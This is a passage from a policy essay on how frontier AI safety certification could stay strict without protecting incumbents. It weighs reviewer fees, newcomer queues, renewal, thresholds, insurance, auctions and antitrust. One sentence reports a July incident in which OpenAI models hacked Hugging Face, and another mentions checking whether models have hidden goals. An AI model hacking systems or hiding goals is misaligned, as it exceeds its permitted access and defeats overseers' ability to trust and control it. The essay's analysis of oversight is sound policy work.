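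On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could be extended in January. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for a 30-day wait, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion in revenue.

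Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain over that model.

None of these cases shows whether protected profits make firms more careful, because no safety certificate kept rivals away from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies had a lot to lose, but their value came from good models and loyal customers. They may also have wanted to avoid another government intervention after seeing releases restricted in June. OpenAI could shelve its earlier model more easily because it had a successor almost ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

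Anthropic also had a political reason. Amodei used the same essay to call for legislated pauses, and a company makes a more convincing case for them if it delays its own model. He described the company's approach as "using market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, so the approach relies on competition rather than protection from it. But CyberScoop reports that he suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors overtook it, so competition may also limit how long Anthropic is willing to wait.

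Moonshot comes closest to a counterexample, because it competes with other cheap models and lets anyone download its own. Its restraint suggests a company doesn't need large protected profits to accept some cost for safety. But the cost may have been small, since most customers don't buy a model for its hacking skills. Moonshot also has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

To isolate the effect, researchers would need an event like the opening of state banking markets, where some banks faced new competitors for reasons unrelated to safety and similar banks didn't. They would also need to know about the unsafe models that AI companies released, not just the ones they announced they were holding back.

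### When competition encourages safety spending

Competition can also reward safety directly. Tsoy considers several businesses, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on the same AI model. If a chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, its agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. An agency that pays for more safety training has fewer such accidents, so its costs fall and it can take business from the others. Because part of each agency's gain comes from its rivals, the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

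An additional competitor can still lead each agency to do less safety training. Suppose a rival's sales lower an agency's price half as much as its own sales do, and accident costs halve whenever safety training doubles. If the agencies do all the additional training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that three agencies each do 29 percent more than would maximise their joint profit, and four each do 41 percent more. But each of the four does about 6 percent less than each of the three, because it sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

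The company that supplies the underlying model has a different incentive. Its safety work benefits every agency, so it does more when more agencies are its customers. But it may still do too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. So the supplier, the company in Tsoy's model most like a frontier developer, is the one more likely to underinvest. Tsoy's model has only one supplier and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether a fourth frontier developer would make the other three more careful about those risks.

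## How to keep a strict standard without keeping certificates scarce

A government can make the safety test as hard as it likes and still give a certificate to every developer whose model passes. Certificates become scarce when something other than the standard holds applicants back, such as a shortage of testers, a privilege for existing holders or a rule that incumbents helped write. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies create some safety risk.

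### Fees that pay for more testers

A certifier could charge every applicant a fee, spend the money on testers and commit to a deadline for its decisions. Drug reviews in the United States became much faster after drug companies agreed to this arrangement in 1992, although the fees explain only part of the speedup.

Adding review capacity could be fairly inexpensive. In the earlier queue example, capacity for one more review a month cut the average time from submission to decision from two months to 20 days. Assuming that capacity cost $10 million a year, it would add about $88,000 to the fee for each of the year's 114 submissions. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic thousands of times as much. The $88,000 would be a heavier burden for a start-up, so the fee should rise with revenue.

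Fees should also cover the certifier's computing costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A certifier that relies on such gifts depends on the company it is examining, and it can examine a rich company more thoroughly than a poor one.

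The main danger is that a certifier will rush an approval just before its deadline. A certifier that misses the deadline could therefore give a small refund and explain the delay publicly, but the application should never be approved automatically. The law should also fix fees in advance, so that companies can't threaten to withhold money from a strict certifier.

### Letting first-time applicants go first

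A certifier could reserve places at the front of the queue for companies that have never held a certificate. In the example, incumbents submit 7.5 models a month and newcomers submit 2. The figures in the table apply if reviewers set aside an incumbent's file whenever a newcomer's arrives.

| Rule | Reviews a month | Newcomers' average stay | Incumbents' average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 10 | 2 months | 2 months |
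| Newcomers first | 10 | 4 days | 2.5 months |
| Newcomers first | 11 | 3 days | 0.8 months |

Newcomers submit so few models that reviewing them first makes incumbents wait only half a month longer. It also gives incumbents a stronger reason to pay for the eleventh review, since they now bear nearly all of the shortage.

A separate team for newcomers would work much worse. If a quarter of the reviewers handled only newcomers, those applicants would still wait two months on average. The incumbents' queue would grow without limit, because their 7.5 submissions would use all the remaining capacity. Reserved places should go back to the general queue whenever no newcomer needs them.

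These figures come from a formula, not from a real certifier. In practice, an incumbent could submit a model through a new subsidiary, so companies under common ownership should count as one. A newcomer could submit an unfinished model to get an early place, so only complete applications should qualify. Incumbents' urgent safety fixes would need an exemption, or the rule could leave a known flaw on the market for weeks.

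### Equal renewal

Grandfathering would end if every certificate expired after the same period and its holder had to pass the current test to get another. Incumbents would then have to pay to meet any unnecessary requirement they proposed. Some might still propose one, because companies with high fixed costs can profit from an expensive rule even when they have to follow it themselves.

Requiring incumbents to renew their certificates on the same terms as newcomers can overload the certifier, as the recertification of medical devices did in Europe. If 20 models need new certificates at once, a certifier that can complete 10 reviews a month and already receives 8 submissions a month would need 10 months to clear them. Staggering the expiry dates would spread out the work. If incumbents need a transition period after the standard rises, newcomers should get the same one, so that a new model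 that passes the old test can be sold until the period ends. This would put more models on sale under the weaker standard. If the danger is too urgent to allow that, the regulator should suspend old and new models alike.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. For example, a certificate might depend on the developer monitoring how customers use the model, and lapse if the developer lets people download the model and run it privately. This rule applies equally to all holders and saves testers from repeating reviews of models that haven't changed.

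### Thresholds that move in both directions

Exempting small developers removes the fixed cost of certification for the companies that can least afford it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, has three tiers, which Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation describes in an article supporting the bill.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
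| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on development | A licensed IVO assesses its safety practices every six months |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on development | An outside auditor checks that it follows its own safety framework |
| Other frontier developers | No minimum | It reports on new models and on serious incidents |

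A company that grew past a threshold could keep selling. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, it would generally have 90 days to publish a safety framework and begin audits.

A company falls into the top tier only if it meets both the spending test and the revenue test, which leaves a gap. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the tier because it had no revenue yet. He wants either test to be enough. This would burden some newcomers, but a company with $10 billion to spend can afford an assessment.

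Who updates a threshold, and how, matters as much as its starting level. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge could raise this number but not lower it. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold will eventually catch smaller companies that might be unable to comply. King has the opposite worry, that better methods will let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by three quarters each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and the bill would no longer cover a new model that had it.

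Both errors can happen at once, so the official needs the power to raise or lower the threshold. King would also let high scores on tests of dangerous abilities bring a model under the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. Ball prefers to regulate the whole company, since developers change their models almost weekly.

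According to PolicyRisk's summary, the official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A threshold could therefore be about two and a half years out of date, which is far too long for frontier AI. Yearly reviews with published reasons would be safer and would give incumbents fewer chances to keep a threshold that suits them.

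### Specifications written without industry money

Incumbents can also shape the test itself. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating three jobs that a standards body might otherwise combine: writing the safety specifications, building the testing tools and evaluating the models. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications. AI companies could fund testing tools for every evaluator to use, for example through the engineering consortium MLCommons.

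A public majority on the board isn't enough to solve this problem. FINRA, the model for the standards body Hassabis proposed, has one, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

The cost is small by government standards. King reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that develops tests for advanced AI. But specialists without industry experience could write tests that miss real weaknesses, so company engineers should be able to criticise draft tests in public but not vote on them. Government funding also exposes the test writers to political pressure, which a budget fixed for several years would reduce.

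### Published figures on queues and rejections

A certifier could publish each quarter how many applications it received, how long each stage took and how many models it rejected, with separate figures for newcomers and incumbents. Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers is well documented because surveys collected many of these numbers.

American AI laws require less. California's SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but the text on GovBuddy doesn't require them to report waiting times or rejection rates. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether the market had enough certifiers.

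With so few applicants, a gap in rejection rates could easily be due to chance. Suppose a certifier rejects 5 of 10 newcomers and 3 of 10 incumbents. Even if it treated both groups identically and their models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large against newcomers about a third of the time. The data would be better evidence of delays, since the certifier can show for each file how long each side waited for the other.

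Publishing figures can also distort a certifier's decisions, since it might improve its average by refusing complicated models or approving them too quickly. Detailed figures could reveal a company's release plans or weaknesses in a rejected model, so the certifier should publish after a short delay and give reasons for rejection only in broad categories.

### Competing certifiers

More testers would shorten the queue at a single certifier, but that certifier would still control all entry to the market. If there are several certifiers, an applicant can go to another when one keeps it waiting.

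*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set safety targets and license private regulators to achieve them, instead of writing detailed rules. For example, a government might want commercial drones to crash no more than once in a million flights. It would require every drone company to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would develop their own methods and compete for customers, while the government would check whether they achieved the target. Clark and Hadfield argue that this would attract money and talent that public agencies lack. It differs from self-regulation because the government decides what counts as safe enough.

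Their paper examines four existing arrangements that mix public and private regulation. It treats the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings, and finds more hopeful lessons in medical-device certification and British legal services. The medical-device example looks less hopeful after Europe's long shortage of certifiers. Leaving certification to private firms doesn't guarantee enough certifiers, especially if accreditation is slow.

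Ball's version is voluntary. Private bodies would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government could authorise as many of these bodies as it wanted. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since turned his proposal into model legislation, according to LawAI.

The two proposals create different risks of scarcity. Under Clark and Hadfield's system, a company that can't find a private regulator breaks the law by operating, so a shortage of regulators could protect incumbents. Under Ball's, that company could still sell its model, just without the legal protection. But careless developers could also skip certification, and people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to get compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party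 AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. California moved away from trading certification for legal protection. LawAI describes a version of SB 813 that offered developers a liability shield, but under the enacted law an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

### Whether developers would choose the most lenient certifier

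In the earlier screening example, the test let through 20 percent of unsafe models. Suppose five certifiers run independent tests of that quality and a developer needs to pass only one. An unsafe model would get through about 67 percent of the time. Real tests would tend to pass the same unsafe models, so the increase would be smaller. A public register of all applications would also limit the increase, because a second certifier would know about the first one's rejection.

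A register can't stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business. The White House accord of September could easily allow this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. One developer could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator, and another by hiring a firm that helped design its safety controls and agreed to examine only a few of them. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

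Credit ratings are the best-known test of whether competition makes certifiers lenient. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor around 2000. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond investors' view of risk less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

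The earlier argument about protected profits would explain this result, but the result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and ratings after allowing for lasting differences between industries. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. A new competitor may therefore improve quality if it doesn't need to please the companies it rates.

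AI certifiers would probably be more tempted to be lenient than rating agencies are. Enough bonds default to expose a lenient agency, whereas a lenient AI certifier might pass unsafe models for years before one caused a disaster. So it would be unwise to let frontier developers choose freely among certifiers and rely on reputation to keep them strict.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their certifier. King expects them to avoid certifiers known to be slow or incompetent, but they could still prefer lenient ones. The bill offers some protection against this, since the government would receive each assessment at the same time as the developer and could revoke a biased certifier's licence. But PolicyRisk reports that certifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

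### Certifiers that developers don't choose

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't pick their auditors. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than to recheck whether an AI model has hidden goals.

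An AI regulator could assign each application at random to an accredited certifier with spare capacity. Adding certifiers would then shorten the queue without making them compete to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, for the same reason. Such a body could itself become a bottleneck, so it should be required to accredit every qualified evaluator and meet deadlines of its own.

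Random assignment weakens the competition that was supposed to make private regulators inventive, because they get customers whether or not they improve their tests. Payment could restore some of their incentive to improve. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that choose between careful and careless testing, and AI companies that see this choice before deciding whether to cut corners.

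Suppose careful testing costs a certifier 1 per company, careless testing costs nothing and catches nobody, and companies behave safely only if the certifier is careful. The government pays 5 under one of two rules.

| Payment rule | Careful certifier earns | Careless certifier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless it missed unsafe behaviour | 4 | 0 |

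Under the first rule, a careful certifier earns no bounty because its customers behave safely and there is nobody to catch. It would earn more by being careless, and the companies would then behave less safely. The second rule rewards the certifier for deterring unsafe behaviour.

The second rule works only if somebody discovers the misses. If the government discovers 10 percent of them, a careless certifier earns 4.5 on average, more than a careful one. With these numbers, the government must discover more than 20 percent to make carelessness less profitable than care. Bova and colleagues therefore say that the government needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This body could retest a random sample of certified models and give more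 work to the certifiers that missed least.

### Insurers instead of certifiers

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) would deal with lenient certifiers through compulsory liability insurance. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim. An insurer that charged $10 million a year to win the customer would lose $10 million a year on average, because its expected claims are $20 million. Leniency would therefore cost the insurer money even if the developer could choose its insurer, whereas a certifier that passed the same model would lose nothing unless somebody punished it.

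Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. Lower risk lets them offer cheaper premiums and reduces their losses on policies already sold, according to a post on the Institute for Law and AI's blog by someone who works for an AI underwriting company. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and monitor driving electronically.

AI insurers would need better information first. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers of frontier models would need outside testers, so limited testing capacity would again be a problem. Insurers would also have little reason to price in damage beyond the most they could have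 to pay, so the risk of a pandemic that cost trillions would barely affect the premium.

Compulsory insurance could create a new barrier to entry, because a start-up with no record of claims might face a very high premium or find no insurer at all. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, which would put the AI companies' own money at stake, enforce standards and review incidents. The companies know one another's risks better than an ordinary insurer does, but incumbents in the mutual might decide whether a rival could get cover. To prevent this, the mutual would have to accept any developer that met published conditions, at a premium set by a published formula.

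### Auctioning a fixed number of certificates

An auction would let the public collect the rent. Suppose four companies in the Cournot example pass the safety test and the government auctions three certificates each year. A company earns 506.25 with a certificate and nothing without one, so competition should push bids close to 506.25. The treasury could collect almost 1,518.75 a year.

The fourth company would still be off the market. Buyers would still pay 32.5 instead of 28, and society would still lose 91.125 a year. The treasury would also gain from keeping certificates scarce, as the next table shows for the case where bidders always outnumber certificates.

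| Certificates sold each year | Price to buyers | Most the treasury could collect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 1,518.75 |
| 4 | 28 | 1,296 |

A government that cared only about this revenue would sell a single certificate.

Yearly payments also weaken deterrence, because a company that pays nearly all of its profit for each year's certificate has little to lose if the certifier refuses it the next one. Selling permanent certificates would give the winners more to lose, but having paid up to 5,062.5 each, they would fight any increase in the number of certificates, like the New York drivers who bought medallions near the peak.

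Governments auction radio frequencies because two broadcasters can't use the same one in the same place without interference. Certificates have no such limit, since one safe model doesn't make another unsafe. It would be easier to defend auctioning a few early review dates while the certifier was still hiring, provided that the proceeds paid for more testers and some places were reserved for newcomers.

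### What competitors may agree on

Several of these designs would have rival AI companies work together. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, whatever their reasons. Courts are more tolerant of agreements on safety standards and usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies in a standards body could generally agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or on a common format for reporting incidents. An agreement on release dates would be much riskier legally, because it could limit output.

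Two Supreme Court cases show how incumbents can use a standards body against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people linked to an established manufacturer used their positions in an engineering society to obtain a letter suggesting that a rival's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Court held the society itself liable. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private association and vote against a proposal to include plastic conduit in its model electrical code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

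An AI standards body could face both problems. A few employees of one company could write an unfavourable interpretation of a rival's test results, or incumbents could pack a vote on whether downloadable models qualify. Open membership wouldn't prevent the second tactic, since the steel companies used it to bring in their voters. Limits on votes per company and a majority without industry ties would offer better protection.

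Government supervision changes how antitrust law applies. Companies may generally ask a government for a rule that hurts their rivals, because the government makes the decision. A state body controlled by competitors is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, a requirement the North Carolina dental board failed to meet. Congress can also exempt a federally supervised body. The White House accord can't grant an exemption because it isn't a law. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan.

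California's SB 813 is fairly safe in this respect because the state agency, rather than the company engineers in its working groups, sets the criteria for certifiers. The law contains no antitrust exemption, so it would not protect a private agreement the engineers made after a meeting.

Ball sees an advantage in using a government or private certifier as an intermediary between developers. They could save effort by sharing safety research, but sharing it directly might break antitrust law. If one company discovered a new way around its model's safeguards, the certifier could warn the others without revealing that company's release plans or prices. Any wider exemption from antitrust law should cover only specified safety information, expire after a few years and require a public official to approve each standard. A supervisor that approved everything would be worse than none, because the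 companies would escape antitrust law without facing any real control.

The table includes developer-chosen certifiers and auctions for comparison.

| Design | Barrier it removes | Safety risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fees tied to deadlines | Shortage of testers | Hurried approvals |
| First-time applicants first | Long waits for newcomers | Unfinished models; slower fixes from incumbents |
| Equal renewal | Privileges for existing holders | Overloaded testers |
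| Size thresholds | Fixed costs for small developers | Dangerous models that escape review |
| Specifications without industry money | Incumbents' influence over the test | Tests that miss weaknesses known to industry |
| Published queue and rejection data | Hidden delays and unequal treatment | Quick decisions made to improve the figures |
| Competing certifiers that developers choose | Control by a single certifier | Lenient certifiers |
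| Competing certifiers assigned at random | Control by a single certifier | Less reason to improve tests |
| Compulsory insurance | Dependence on a certifier's approval, if insurance replaces it | Too little weight on disasters beyond the insurer's means |
| Auction of a fixed number | None; the public collects the rent | Less to lose from withdrawal, if companies pay yearly |
| Supervised standards body under antitrust limits | Incumbents' power to vote rivals out | Slower sharing of safety findings |
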